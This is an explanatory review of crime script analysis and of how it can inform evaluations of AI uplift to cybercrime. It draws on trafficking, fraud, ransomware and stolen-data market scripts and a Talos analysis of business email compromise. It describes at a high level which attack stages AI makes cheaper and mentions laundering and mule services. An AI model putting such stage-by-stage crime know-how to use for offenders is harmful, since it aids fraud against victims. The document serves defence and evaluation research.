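# Crime scripts and the evaluation of AI-enabled cyberattacks

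## Crime scripts, attack chains and AI uplift

Crime script analysis is a method in criminology for describing each step of a particular type of crime, from preparation to the getaway and its aftermath. The word "script" comes from the theatre and does not refer to computer code. Criminologists write crime scripts mainly to show police forces, companies and regulators where they could intervene. They developed the method by studying offences such as car theft and burglary, and have since applied it to trafficking, fraud and cybercrime. It is also relevant to the newer problem of assessing whether an AI model would help someone carry out a cyberattack.

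AI companies and government institutes approach that problem with capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, or help a person do, in a given domain. Many of the cyber ones are capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which the solver proves success by finding a hidden piece of text. Others put written questions to the model, or place it on a cyber range, a simulated network where it can safely attempt a multi-step attack. A score from any of these is hard to turn into a judgement about crime. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of a model that does well at reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions). A defender who learns the score still does not know whether to buy new protection or rewrite the plan for handling incidents. The *International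 AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that most cyber evaluations test isolated skills rather than a whole attack, and warns that results from tests in which the model reads a program's source code do not carry over reliably to targets whose code the attacker cannot see. Question-and-answer tests are even weaker evidence. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends them for tracking a model during development, but expresses doubt that they reflect an attacker's higher skills on their own.

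Cybercrime involves a good deal besides hacking. Somebody who wants to extort money from a company has to choose a victim, get into its network, frighten its managers and collect the payment without getting caught. A model that is very good at breaking in does little for a person who has no way of collecting the money. The available tests fall well short of covering all these steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a measure of AI ability for each step of an attack, and for every step it falls back on one of two benchmarks, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks or a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. It had no benchmark for social engineering, which means deceiving people rather than machines.

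### The script idea and its move into criminology

The concept of a script comes from cognitive science. In the 1970s Roger Schank and Robert Abelson, who were trying to get computers to understand stories, proposed that people store their knowledge of routine events as standard sequences of actions, or scripts. Their favourite example was a restaurant visit, in which a customer enters, waits for a table, gets the menu, orders, eats, gets the bill, pays and leaves. Someone who knows this script can follow a story that leaves out many of the steps, and can behave sensibly in a restaurant they have never visited.

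In 1994 the criminologist Derek Cornish applied the idea to crime in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*. He complained that researchers and police knew a fair amount about a few moments of an offence, such as the choice of target, but much less about the rest. Crimes also look simpler than they are, because an experienced offender runs through the routine quickly and without much thought, and onlookers mistake a practised procedure for an impulsive act. Cornish borrowed psychology's distinction between "knowing that" and "knowing how". Facts turn into skill through practice, and the person then finds the original facts harder to recall, which is one reason offenders often give accounts with little detail.

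He offers the script as a metaphor and does not claim that it describes what goes on in offenders' heads. Analysts can use it as a list of things to look for: scenes, and the cast, props and locations in each. Diners and waiters agree to play their parts in a restaurant, but an offender has to force or trick victims and bystanders into theirs, in mostly hostile surroundings. The scripts of practised offenders therefore come to include many detours and fallback options.

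To keep analysts from skipping routine stages, Cornish adapts what he calls a universal script, a general order of scenes that fits almost any offence. The offender prepares, enters the setting, and waits for the right conditions or creates them. Next come the actions that lead up to the crime, such as picking a target, approaching it and getting at it. The main act (labelled "doing") follows, then the immediate aftermath and the exit. Much of the script's value is in showing which stages the evidence leaves out. "Crimes as Scripts", a companion paper in the Florida Statistical Analysis Center's *Proceedings of the International Seminar on Environmental Criminology and Crime Analysis* (1994), recasts an existing study of car thieves as a series of scenes. The study turned out to have very little on how the thieves prepared, searched for a car or got rid of it.

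Scripts also come at different levels of detail. One of Cornish's examples narrows from theft of property to robbery, then to robbery from the person, and finally to subway mugging, which he calls a track. He wants prevention work to start from tracks and to generalise slowly, if at all. A joyrider who wants an hour's fast driving and a gang that exports cars may break into a car in the same way, but they choose different vehicles, need different helpers and do different things with the car afterwards, so a measure that stops the joyrider may not stop the gang.

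### From scenes to intervention points

All this had a practical purpose. Situational crime prevention tries to stop crimes by changing the circumstances in which people commit them. It makes an offence take more effort, carry more risk or bring less reward, and it leaves the offender's character alone. By the early 1990s the approach had a large stock of measures but no systematic way of placing them along the whole course of a crime. A script supplies one, because every scene in it is a possible intervention point, a stage at which someone can make the crime harder, riskier or less rewarding. The Florida Statistical Analysis Center volume has a worked case of this, for graffiti:

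| Scene | What the graffiti writer does | Preventive measure |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Buys a spray can; finds a good setting | Rules on sales; a city programme of painting over graffiti |
| Entry | Enters the setting | Access control; screening at entrances and exits |
| Precondition | Loiters | Surveillance |
| Instrumental precondition | Selects a target | Removal of the target |
| Instrumental initiation | Approaches the target | Surveillance |
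| Instrumental actualization | Reaches the target | Protective screens; a legal place to paint |
| Doing | Sprays | Graffiti-resistant paint |
| Postcondition | Gets away quietly | Moisture-activated alarm |
| Exit | Leaves the setting | Screening at entrances and exits |
| Doing (later) | "Gets up", that is, has the work seen | Rapid cleaning |

Rules on selling spray paint increase the effort required, and they act before the writer reaches a wall. Surveillance increases the risk. Rapid cleaning happens after the writer has gone home and reduces the reward, because graffiti is meant to be seen by other people. Someone who considered only the moment of spraying would probably have thought of just the resistant paint and perhaps a camera. The table places each measure at the scene where it would act, but it doesn't show how well any of them works.

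A more elaborate script in the same paper describes "ringing", the trade of stealing cars, giving them false identities and selling them on. It has five acts: steal, conceal, disguise, market and dispose. The offenders need disused premises, false documents, a safe telephone number and a newspaper advertisement. The people involved change from act to act, and two of the five do not share the plan.

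Cornish uses ringing to show why blocking one method may not stop a crime. If each of the five acts can be carried out in two ways, there are 2⁵, or 32, possible routes from theft to sale, and blocking one way of doing one act still leaves 16. In practice most of the combinations would not work, and offenders settle on a few tried ones, but they could turn to others if circumstances change. He suggests listing such combinations in advance to anticipate displacement, in which offenders shift to another target, method, time or place after an intervention.

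### The security field's own staged models

Staged models in computer security have a different origin. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns*, adapted theirs from American military doctrine, where a "kill chain" is the series of steps for finding and striking a target. They worked for the defence company Lockheed Martin and were concerned with well-funded groups that attacked the same victims repeatedly over several years. Ordinary incident response began only after such a group had got in. Their model, now called the Cyber Kill Chain, is the best-known attack chain and has seven phases. The intruder studies the target (reconnaissance), builds a malicious payload (weaponization), gets it to the victim (delivery), triggers it (exploitation), installs a lasting foothold (installation) and opens a channel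 for remote control (command and control). Only then can the intruder pursue the attack's goal, typically stealing data (actions on objectives).

The paper then sets out defences against each phase in a grid, like the graffiti table. At the exploitation phase, for example, monitoring software may detect the intruder's code, and a patch removes the flaw that the code relies on. The paper's list of related models includes situational crime prevention, an approach from criminology that other researchers had already adapted to the problem of dishonest insiders.

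Hutchins and colleagues argue that a single successful defence breaks the chain, because the intruder has to complete every phase. That holds for one attempt. Over a campaign, the car thieves' 32 routes are a better guide, because a blocked intruder can return by another route. The paper's own illustration shows this. In December the defenders block a delivery and discover a previously unknown exploit. In March the intruder returns with the same exploit but a new means of delivery, which gets past the earlier defences. The defenders still stop the attack because they have already seen the exploit. The paper therefore advises defenders to reconstruct every phase of every attempt, including the failed ones, so that the intruder has to put in the extra work of changing everything each time.

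ATT&CK, a public catalogue kept by the American non-profit MITRE, is more detailed. Rodriguez and colleagues describe it as a matrix of behaviour from real attacks. Its "tactics" are attackers' goals, such as gaining initial access or stealing data, and each tactic lists "techniques", the specific methods attackers have used to reach that goal. Analysts use it more as a reference list than as an account of how an attack unfolds, and pick the entries that match a given attack.

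Both models are narrower than the script for ringing. They describe what an intruder does to a computer far more exactly than any crime script is likely to, and ATT&CK also covers the acquisition of tools beforehand. But they have little room for who recruits whom, which supplier the attacker depends on, when the attacker decides to give up, or how stolen data turns into money. A chain can cover more than this. Hutchins and colleagues mention a military model of roadside bombings that starts with the bombers' funding. But the Cyber Kill Chain suits a company defending its own network, which can act only on what reaches that network.

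The omission matters more for a criminal gang than for a state agency, which pays its staff from a budget and needs no buyer for what it steals. A gang needs a buyer or a victim willing to pay, so a model that stops at the theft leaves out how the gang makes its money. Crime scripts include that stage, but they require evidence about offenders' dealings with one another, which is harder to get than traces on a server. Criminologists also have doubts about how well reconstructed scripts match events.

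### Uplift

Evaluators use "uplift" to mean the difference AI makes to an offender's success, speed, cost or scale, compared with the same offender without it. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define a human uplift study as one that measures how much access to a model changes people's performance on a task. Researchers usually assign participants at random to work with or without the model. The name is slightly misleading, they note, because not every such study finds an improvement.

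Rodriguez and colleagues separate capability uplift, where AI lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, where it makes attacks faster or more numerous. The two need different measurements. An expert who already succeeds nine times in ten can gain at most ten percentage points in success rate, so any effect of AI will show mainly in hours saved or in the number of victims. A trial that counts only successes will therefore tend to miss what AI does for skilled gangs. A novice who never succeeds has no finishing time, so a trial that times only those who finish will miss most novices.

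The distinction between knowing that and knowing how suggests that the kind of AI tool also matters. A chatbot can explain a step, but the novice still has to perform it. An AI agent, a system that takes actions on a computer itself, can perform the step, so the novice doesn't need to practice it. Two studies from the research institute RAND are consistent with this. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) gave half its participants AI models from 2025 and found mostly statistically insignificant uplift in completing whole attacks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) later tested an AI agent on the same challenges, and it solved all of them with little guidance. The second study also used newer models, so the comparison cannot separate the effect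 of using an agent from the effect of using a better model.

Any figure for uplift also depends on the baseline, meaning what the offender would have had otherwise. Evaluators often use ordinary internet access. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, grades a model's answers partly by whether they go beyond what experts would expect a web search to yield. A model that only repeated the first page of search results would look dangerous against a baseline of no help, but would show no uplift over web search.

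Even web search may now be the wrong comparison, since the realistic alternative to a new model is often last year's model. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies in cybersecurity, biosecurity and other fields, and shifting baselines were a recurring difficulty. The spread of AI into everyday software also makes it hard to keep a control group free of it. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that trend. Even at the February rate, a study that takes a year from design to publication spans about two and a half doublings, so a published uplift figure needs a date as well as a baseline.

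It also needs an offender type, which is a class of attacker defined by skill, resources, organisation and aim. Mai and colleagues use three: lone offenders without technical skills, lone offenders with them, and organised groups whose members may have specialised roles. Cornish makes much the same point in theatrical terms, writing that a crime has casting requirements and that the people available must be able to play the parts. AI could change who is able to play them, for instance by letting one person fill a role for which a gang would have had to recruit a specialist.

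The evidence so far is mixed on whether novices or experts gain more from AI. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, novices appeared to benefit more than technically trained participants, but the results were too uncertain to establish this. A three-day capture-the-flag competition run by the training company Hack The Box suggested the reverse. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* that elite teams with AI agents completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks as elite teams without them, while less-skilled teams did worse with AI. Across all teams, the ratio was at most 1.4. However, only 120 of the 1,078 teams used agents, and teams were not randomly assigned to use them, so the elite teams that chose AI may have been stronger to begin with. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar unresolved debate in biosecurity over whether AI mainly makes experts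 more efficient or gives novices abilities they lacked.

How much AI helps an offender must depend partly on where that offender gets stuck. Researchers call a stage a bottleneck if it takes a large share of an attack's resources or stops many attempts. A lone novice's bottleneck may be getting into the network at all, while a gang that has broken into dozens of companies may struggle mainly to move the money. Help with writing an exploit could then make an attack possible for the novice but save the gang only a few hours.

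## Scripts reconstructed from trafficking, fraud and cybercrime cases

To find out where offenders get stuck, researchers need evidence of what happens at each stage of a crime, but hardly anyone sees a crime from beginning to end. Analysts therefore reconstruct scripts from records of many cases of one type of crime. They note the actions, decisions, people and tools involved, put the actions in order and merge those that recur. The resulting script describes a typical course for that crime, often with a few variants. Some analysts sort the actions under the scenes of Cornish's universal script, others draw up their own template, and many seem to work by intuition.

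Much of what is known about the method as a whole comes from one systematic review, which searched the literature by fixed, repeatable rules. *Crime scripting* (Dehghanniri and Borrion, 2021) covered more than 100 scripts published between 1994 and 2018. *Goal-driven Elaboration of Crime Scripts*, Dehghanniri's doctoral thesis at University College London, details a version of the review that ends in 2016. That search found 543 publications, of which 289 dealt with scripts in Cornish's sense and only 61 contained original scripts, 100 in total. About 80% of the 289 appeared in the last eight years of the period, so most work on the method is much more recent than its 1994 origin. Few people specialise in the method. Almost three quarters of the 341 authors had written only one of the publications.

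Cyber-fraud has the most scripts (20), followed by other fraud (14), theft (13), terrorism (12) and drug offences (11). Dehghanniri suggests that cybercrime leads partly because researchers who want to stop an attack often start by modelling it, and partly because computers log data transfers, which makes evidence easier to get. Trafficking has five scripts, which cover both cigarette smuggling and trafficking in people. Child sex trafficking is counted under sexual offences. The true number of scripts may be much higher, since analysts may not publish a script that rests on intelligence reports or could help offenders.

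### What each kind of record leaves out

Only three of the 61 publications relied entirely on data the researchers had collected themselves, and eleven gave no information about their data. Most of the others relied at least partly on records made for another purpose, such as convicting a suspect.

Police files can record in detail who dealt with whom, because detectives want to identify accomplices. But a file exists only if someone reported the crime or the police came across it. In *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks*, Meurs, Junger and colleagues set out to measure how many ransomware attacks on Dutch businesses go unreported. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They used capture-recapture, a technique ecologists developed to count animals. Suppose the police know of 100 attacks, a security firm knows of 80, and 20 attacks appear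 on both lists. The police then know of a quarter of the firm's cases. If they also know of a quarter of all attacks, the total is 400. The calculation assumes that being on one list does not affect the chance of being on the other. If the firm urged its clients to call the police, the overlap would be larger and the estimate too low. Meurs and colleagues combined three sources, which allows some checking for such links.

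Court records are narrower, because they concentrate on what the prosecution has to prove and cover only offenders who were caught and charged. Dehghanniri cites a script of clandestine drug laboratories that Chiu, Leclerc and Townsley built from court data. They explained that the gaps in their table of stages and interventions were points where the analysis had not revealed enough to suggest a preventive measure.

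Interviews can provide reasons for offenders' actions that aren't recorded in any file. However, experienced offenders tend to leave out routine details, and some lie. Investigators and security specialists have seen many cases, but they usually get involved only after the crime. *Your files have been encrypted* (Matthijsse, van 't Hoff-de Goede and Leukfeldt, 2023) uses ten expert interviews to supplement 44 court documents from the Netherlands and English-speaking countries in building a ransomware script.

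Fraud victims can often describe the conversation in detail, but they know little about how the offenders chose them, how many people were involved or where the money went. *Fake it till you make it* (Asyalı, 2026) raises this problem for "pig butchering", a scam in which the offender builds a relationship with the victim online and then steers them into a fake investment. Earlier research on such scams relied mainly on victims' narratives and court documents, and made little use of the offenders' own material, such as manuals for running the operation.

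Online markets partly fill that gap, because offenders there write to one another without a researcher prompting them, and many are still at large. Hutchings and Holt (2015), in *A crime script analysis of the online stolen data market*, studied 1,889 exchanges on 13 forums, ten in Russian and three in English, where people traded stolen financial and personal data between 2007 and 2012. They could not see the private messages in which buyers and sellers did most of their bargaining, and the sample included no invitation-only forums. Some participants may have been police officers or researchers posing as criminals, and sellers had reason to exaggerate.

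Combining sources helps most when they have different gaps. Adding court records to police files reveals little more about offenders who got away, since neither source covers them. Forum posts cover some of those offenders but contain almost nothing about victims.

### Trafficking

Trafficking for sexual exploitation suits the method because it can go on for months and different people may recruit, move, house and exploit the victims. Savona, Giommoni and Mancuso (2014), in *Human Trafficking for Sexual Exploitation in Italy*, applied it to two cases obtained from state prosecutors, one from Campobasso involving indoor prostitution and one from Ancona involving outdoor prostitution. Scripting them separately follows Cornish's advice to begin with narrow tracks. Victims in flats meet different outsiders from victims on the street, so different people could intervene. Two cases cannot show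 how common either pattern is, and prosecutors are likely to hand over the cases they have documented best.

The best-known British example is a script by Brayley, Cockbain and Laycock (2011) of internal child sex trafficking, in which offenders exploit British children within the UK. Hutchings and Holt summarise its stages as finding, grooming and abusing the victims. Brayley and colleagues made their own template, filled it from police reports and other data, and used the script to prompt a structured brainstorming session on possible interventions. Dehghanniri considers this an unsatisfactory test of the script because the participants did not have to consider practical limits, nobody evaluated their proposals, and there was no comparison group working with a poor script or none. The session showed that people can generate ideas from a script, but they might have had the same ideas from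 reading the case files.

Cockbain and Wortley (2015), in *Everyday atrocities*, returned to the same crime with data from six major police investigations and found it more ordinary than its popular image as a highly sophisticated, skilled and well-organised business. This matters for prevention because teachers, shopkeepers and others nearby have a chance to notice a crime that fits into people's daily routines. It also matters for estimates of uplift, because an analyst who overrates the skill a crime requires will overrate what an offender gains from a tool that supplies skill.

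### Fraud

*Fraud against businesses both online and offline* (Junger, Wang and Schlömer, 2020) compares 100 cases each of three kinds of fraud against Dutch businesses. In CEO fraud, the offender poses as the head of a company and tells an employee to make a payment. In contract fraud, the offender tricks a business into an agreement. In ghost invoice fraud, the offender bills a business for something it never ordered or received. All three end with an employee sending money to a criminal, but the offenders made contact in different ways. They used email in 95% of the CEO frauds, the telephone in 88% of the contract frauds, and post in all the ghost invoice frauds.

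A single script for "business fraud" would have hidden differences in how offenders contact victims. An evaluation of how well a model writes deceptive emails would be relevant to the contact stage of CEO fraud but would reveal little about a fraud that depends on a telephone call. The cases date from 2020 or earlier, so offenders may have changed channels since.

Junger and colleagues also found that fraudsters take account of a firm's size and the time of year, and that frauds that took more effort tended to bring in more money. Fraudsters may work harder on richer targets, so the correlation does not prove that extra effort brings in more money. But if effort limits the more profitable frauds, a tool that reduces it could make more of them worth attempting. The study concludes that vigilant employees are the most effective protection, but it used case records rather than a trial, so it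 could not directly measure what would have happened in the same firm with better-trained staff.

The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet* (2023) reviewed existing scripts and identified elements that recur across different online frauds: contacting the victim, recruiting people who make the fraud possible, and using money mules, who let criminals pass stolen money through their bank accounts. Some of these frauds still use older methods. In one Australian pension scam, offenders made cold calls and also ran websites to recruit consumers.

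Several recent scripts cover romance scams, in which the offender feigns love to get money. Wang and Kelsay's *The prevention of online romance scams using a crime script analysis* (2025) develops a "victim script", an account of the scam from the victim's side. Dehghanniri's review mentions a 2013 paper by Leclerc that had already extended scripts to victims. The approach suits romance scams because they succeed only if the victim replies, keeps the relationship going and eventually authorises a payment. A friend or a bank clerk could interrupt that sequence without knowing anything about the offender. A victim's account cannot show how often the first contact fails, because it leaves out the people the same scammer approached without success.

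Abubakari, Lazarus and Oseh-Ovarah (2026), in *A crime script perspective on mapping the entry, continuation, and exit pathways*, trace how people enter romance fraud, continue in it and leave. Starting the script at entry adds recruitment as a possible intervention point, well before any victim receives a message.

### Steps that offenders buy

A gang does not need to be good at everything. Hutchings and Holt arranged the whole stolen-data trade under Cornish's scenes, and at most of them they found somebody selling help:

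| Scene | What traders do | Help on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Set up accounts, protect their identity, choose a market, learn the trade | Hosting, false documents, free tutorials, paid tuition |
| Entry | Learn the market's slang and rules | Glossaries |
| Precondition | Obtain data or make other goods to sell | Tools for stealing data; stock for resale |
| Instrumental precondition | Advertise; have goods checked | Advertising space; checks by moderators |
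| Instrumental initiation | Exchange news of arrests; negotiate | Tutorials on dealing with sellers |
| Instrumental actualization | Send and receive payment | Escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides are satisfied |
| Doing | Package and deliver the goods | Couriers |
| Postcondition | Protect their reputation; turn stolen data into money | Cash-out services, money mules |
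| Exit | Launder the proceeds | Money launderers |

Besides buyers and sellers, the roles include suppliers, moderators who enforce the rules, administrators who run the forums and teachers who write the tutorials. One person may fill several roles. Hutchings and Holt observe that stealing the data can involve complex hacking, but the processes that support its sale and misuse resemble those of offline illicit markets. Much of the activity they describe concerns trust. Sellers cheated buyers so often that forum members had a word for such sellers, "rippers", and moderators offered to test goods and vouch for sellers. The researchers saw no sign that any seller had failed the test.

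Leukfeldt (2020), in *Organized Financial Cybercrime*, likewise describes online markets where offenders can buy knowledge, tools and services fairly easily, and where ratings help them identify reliable sellers. The trade has also spread beyond the forums to Telegram. *Stolen data markets on Telegram* applied script analysis to 16 public and private meeting places on the messaging app, where vendors offered enormous quantities of personal and financial data.

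Ransomware crime has a similar division of labour. In ransomware-as-a-service, developers supply malicious software to other criminals, usually for a share of the ransom, and those criminals carry out the attacks. Matthijsse and colleagues wrote their script because most earlier research had concentrated on the technology or on particular stages, and less on the whole process and the people in it. Meurs, Junger and colleagues propose another script in *Ransomware* (2022) and examine how the attacker's effort, the type of victim and the context affect the ransom and the losses. They find a link between the use of ransomware-as-a-service and the victim's financial loss. This could be because the service makes attacks more damaging, or because the criminals who use it choose bigger targets.

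The groups behind these attacks also come and go. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Analysing the evolution and activities of ransomware criminal groups* combined script analysis with a study of how long groups remained active. It covered groups that attacked organisations in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom between 2020 and 2022. A script that describes one group's habits may therefore soon be out of date, even if the stages themselves persist.

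If a novice can already hire someone to do a step, evaluators should ask whether a model does it more cheaply, faster or more reliably than the hired help. Comparing the model only with a novice working alone may overstate the risk. A model that writes malicious software may add little for a novice who has money and a trustworthy supplier, but it could matter a great deal to one who has neither, or who fears that the supplier is a ripper or a police officer.

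*Recruiting co-offenders for financial cybercrime* analysed 15 closed Dutch police investigations into criminal networks, some of which carried out phishing (tricking people into giving up login details or other sensitive data). The core members needed money mules and both professional and recruited facilitators. They found these people offline and through social media, especially Telegram and Snapchat, and promised some of them money.

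### Getting the money out

A thief who has stolen bank details still has to get the money out. Banks may block a suspicious transfer or ask for a further code, and a payment into the thief's own account leads the police to the thief. To break that trail, a member of the network transfers the money into the account of a money mule, and somebody quickly withdraws it as cash. The mule is the person most exposed to arrest.

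In the stolen-data script, cashing out takes two steps near the end. Traders first convert stolen data or electronic balances into a usable form, then launder the proceeds to hide their origin. Both services were on sale, and laundering cost more. One advertiser charged 25 to 30% of the sum. Another charged 8 to 15% for handling clean money in the United States but left clients with only 45% of dirty money. A third took half the resale price for receiving and selling goods that others had bought with stolen cards. These are single advertisements from more than a decade ago, so they are not a reliable guide to current prices. They suggest that criminals gave up a large share of their proceeds to get at the money, which is one sign of a bottleneck.

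Traders on the forums openly advertised laundering but generally did not discuss how they did it. An analyst can learn from their posts that this stage exists, who offered to perform it and roughly what it cost, but not which part of it is hard.

Snaphaan proposes "financial crime scripting" so that analysts cover the whole financial side of profit-driven crime, including how offenders finance a crime and how they launder the proceeds. Financing comes at the start of the script, so an analyst who begins with the theft will overlook it. It matters especially for bought services, because a beginner must pay for most of them before earning anything. On the forums that Hutchings and Holt studied, sellers of goods usually wanted payment before delivery.

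### How far to trust a reconstructed script

Ekblom and Gill (2015), in *Rewriting the Script*, support the method but think its central concept is muddled. Schank and Abelson were interested in routines that people perform almost without thinking, whereas crime analysts take a routine apart to find the decisions in it. Writers have also used "script" to mean what an offender knows, what an offender does or the event that results. The definition affects prevention. If the script is knowledge, prevention could mean stopping people from acquiring it, but if it is behaviour on a particular night, prevention has to change the setting.

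To remedy this, Ekblom and Gill define a script as an abstract description of a structured sequence of behaviour, and separate competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. Competence can come from practice, imitation, instruction or a ready-made tool. Their example of the last is the "script kiddie" (where "script" means code), an unskilled person who produces computer viruses with software that someone else wrote. Evaluators have a similar fear about AI. Ekblom and Gill also distinguish empirical scripts, which record what offenders regularly do, from explanatory scripts, which include the goals and causes behind each step. An empirical script may be enough to link a series of burglaries, but predicting what offenders will do with a new tool requires an explanatory one, because they will drop a step that served only to get round a difficulty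 once that difficulty is gone.

Cornish offered the script only as a metaphor. Many practitioners would prefer something simpler, and Tompson and Chainey reduced the universal script to four stages when they scripted illegal waste disposal. Ekblom and Gill are sympathetic because they found that assigning actions to the universal script's abstract stages can take more work than analysing the actions themselves. But they warn that fewer stages may also mean fewer intervention points.

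A more damaging problem is that most scripts describe offenders who got caught, after crimes that got far enough for someone to record them. Caught offenders may be less careful than the rest, but the absence of failed attempts is worse for anyone looking for bottlenecks. If nine out of ten would-be fraudsters give up because they can't find a mule, and the files contain only the tenth, recruiting a mule will look like a routine step. *Examining the cyclical nature of crimes* (2025), a study of data theft from organisations, therefore urges researchers to consider failed attacks as well as successful ones. Forum posts help a little, since they include beginners' questions and advertisements from people looking for help. Hutchings and Holt counted 33 participants who asked for specialist knowledge and two who offered themselves as apprentices, but it is unclear from the posts how many of them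 went on to commit a crime.

Real crimes can also repeat stages or follow no fixed order, which a table with one row per stage does not show. *Examining the cyclical nature of crimes* uses a "looped" script because its findings did not fit the usual view of crime as a linear process. *Love as bait* (2025), a review of research on romance scams, similarly faults earlier models for neglecting the scammers' ability to adapt, the lack of a fixed order and the fact that some victims are scammed again. A linear script would end such a scam at the last payment, although a second scam may begin at that point.

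Analysts can add branches to a script, but the number of routes soon far exceeds the car thieves' 32. Ekblom and Gill calculate that ten decision points with three options each produce nearly 60,000 variations (3¹⁰). Computer security represents such branches with attack trees, which divide an attacker's goal into alternative ways of reaching it. Filling in a tree takes detailed evidence. Where evidence is missing, analysts have to accept a less detailed tree or imagine being the offender, and readers may not be able to tell which branches came from cases and which were imagined.

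Dehghanniri tested how much a script depends on the person writing it, using 21 Dutch students of safety and security who had never scripted a crime. After some training, they watched the same silent 33-second film of an armed robbery in a shop and wrote a script of it. All the scripts had some information on the main stages, but they differed widely in how complete they were. The participants were beginners and the film was short and speeded up, so the experiment doesn't show that experienced analysts would disagree as much. On the other hand, the students all had identical evidence, which analysts of a real crime type seldom have.

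In a second experiment, Dehghanniri showed groups of participants a film of a bank card theft and told some of them what their scripts would be for. Those participants tended to select details that seemed relevant to that purpose and ignore others. An analyst who writes a script to find out where AI helps criminals will therefore probably notice every step that involves writing or code, but may overlook physical steps such as driving to the cash machine.

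More structured methods might reduce these differences and would let others trace an error to its source. They also take longer to learn, which could discourage practitioners. Researchers can rarely check one published script against another, because they prefer to script crimes that nobody has covered before and do not usually release their raw data. Borrion lists qualities for judging a script, including completeness, accuracy, transparency and traceability, but few researchers have reported formally checking their own scripts.

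There is even less evidence on whether scripts improve prevention than on whether they are accurate. Dehghanniri found no attempt between 1994 and 2016 to measure what scripting contributes. A fair test would give two groups of analysts the same case files, have only one group use a script, and compare the quality of the interventions they proposed. Scripting may still work even though it hasn't been tested this way. As Dehghanniri points out, military engineers must have thought through an attack step by step when they planned walls and watchtowers, centuries before Cornish named the practice. By the same argument, a quick, rough script may be good enough for most problems, but the review found too little evidence to decide.

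## Expert judgements of which stages AI makes cheaper

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, published a quick, rough crime script in a post titled *Describing attacks with crime script analysis*. The post explicitly applies Cornish's method to business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a superior and sends a message asking for an urgent payment, as in the Dutch CEO frauds.

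Talos uses crime scripts partly because people without technical training can follow them, a reason criminologists seldom stress. It finds the Cyber Kill Chain too rigid for many attacks because the chain allows only one order of steps. MITRE's Attack Flow, which joins ATT&CK techniques into diagrams with branches and loops, is more exact, but the diagrams can put off non-technical readers. Treasurers, who are among the people who receive these messages, can follow a story in everyday language.

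### Cheap preparation and small victims

Talos divides the scam into seven steps. The first four are the slow preparatory work of finding a victim, a person to impersonate and a plausible pretext. In the fifth, the attacker writes a message to suit the organisation, and in the sixth sends it. In the seventh, the victim either pays or becomes suspicious.

According to Talos, the scam used to be confined mostly to larger businesses because each attempt took time to prepare. AI can now automate the first four steps and tailor the message, so attackers can move from a few large frauds to many small ones. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker spends $200 worth of time preparing each attempt, and one attempt in fifty succeeds. Each success then costs $10,000 in preparation, so a victim who can lose only $2,000 isn't worth targeting. If automation cuts preparation to $2 per attempt, each success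 costs $100 and the same victim becomes profitable.

This works only if the other costs stay low. The attacker still has to launder each payment, and some of the launderers who advertised on the stolen-data forums took a quarter of the money or more. A percentage fee would leave small frauds profitable, but if every fraud needs its own money mule, the cost of recruiting one could make small sums unattractive again. Talos mentions that the scammer has to launder the money quickly but proposes no intervention at that stage.

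The post contains no measurements and illustrates its point with an attempted fraud on a small community sports club, whose treasurer noticed that the tone of an email was wrong. Talos doesn't say that the sender used AI, and one failed attempt cannot show that small organisations get more of these messages than they used to. In an earlier post, *The democratisation of business email compromise fraud*, Talos nonetheless told readers that such scams are "for everyone now". A proper test would compare the size of victims, and the effort attackers put in, before and after AI tools became common. The Dutch study of business fraud looked at both firm size and effort, so repeating it with recent cases would provide part of that comparison.

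Talos suggests interventions at every stage of the script up to the payment. It would disrupt the preparation by planting fictitious organisations online for attackers' AI tools to find. A message to one of these organisations is suspicious because they do no real business, so defenders can block its source. AI companies could watch for repeated patterns of research and message writing, although Talos admits that malicious requests are hard to tell from ordinary business ones. Talos considers delivery the most effective point to intervene, because email providers can slow down or block an account that suddenly sends a lot of mail. The victim's organisation can also insist on a verified purchase order and a delay before any payment.

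The ranking of these measures is also a judgement. Limits on outgoing mail suit the kind of fraud Talos predicts, because an attacker who targets many small victims has to send many messages. They would do less against someone who sends a single well-prepared email to a large company, or who spreads the messages over many accounts. An AI company also cannot observe an attacker who runs a freely available model on their own computer.

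### An early grid of phases and attackers

Talos describes one unspecified attacker, although the same tool may help a beginner and a professional at different stages. Hamin and Scott (2024) had already tried to separate the two in *Hacking with AI*, a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. They condensed the tactics in ATT&CK into a few phases. For each phase, they asked whether generative AI (systems that produce text, code, images or sound) could make sophisticated attackers better at it, and whether it could bring in unsophisticated attackers or let them do more.

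| Phase | Improves sophisticated attackers? | Brings in unsophisticated attackers, or lets them do more? |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Maybe | Yes |
| Gaining access: social engineering | Yes | Yes |
| Gaining access: finding vulnerabilities | No, but likely to improve | No |
| Gaining privileges and moving through the network | No | Maybe, limited by reliability |
| Impact, such as encrypting or stealing files | No | Maybe, limited by reliability |
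| Evading defences | No, but likely to improve | No |

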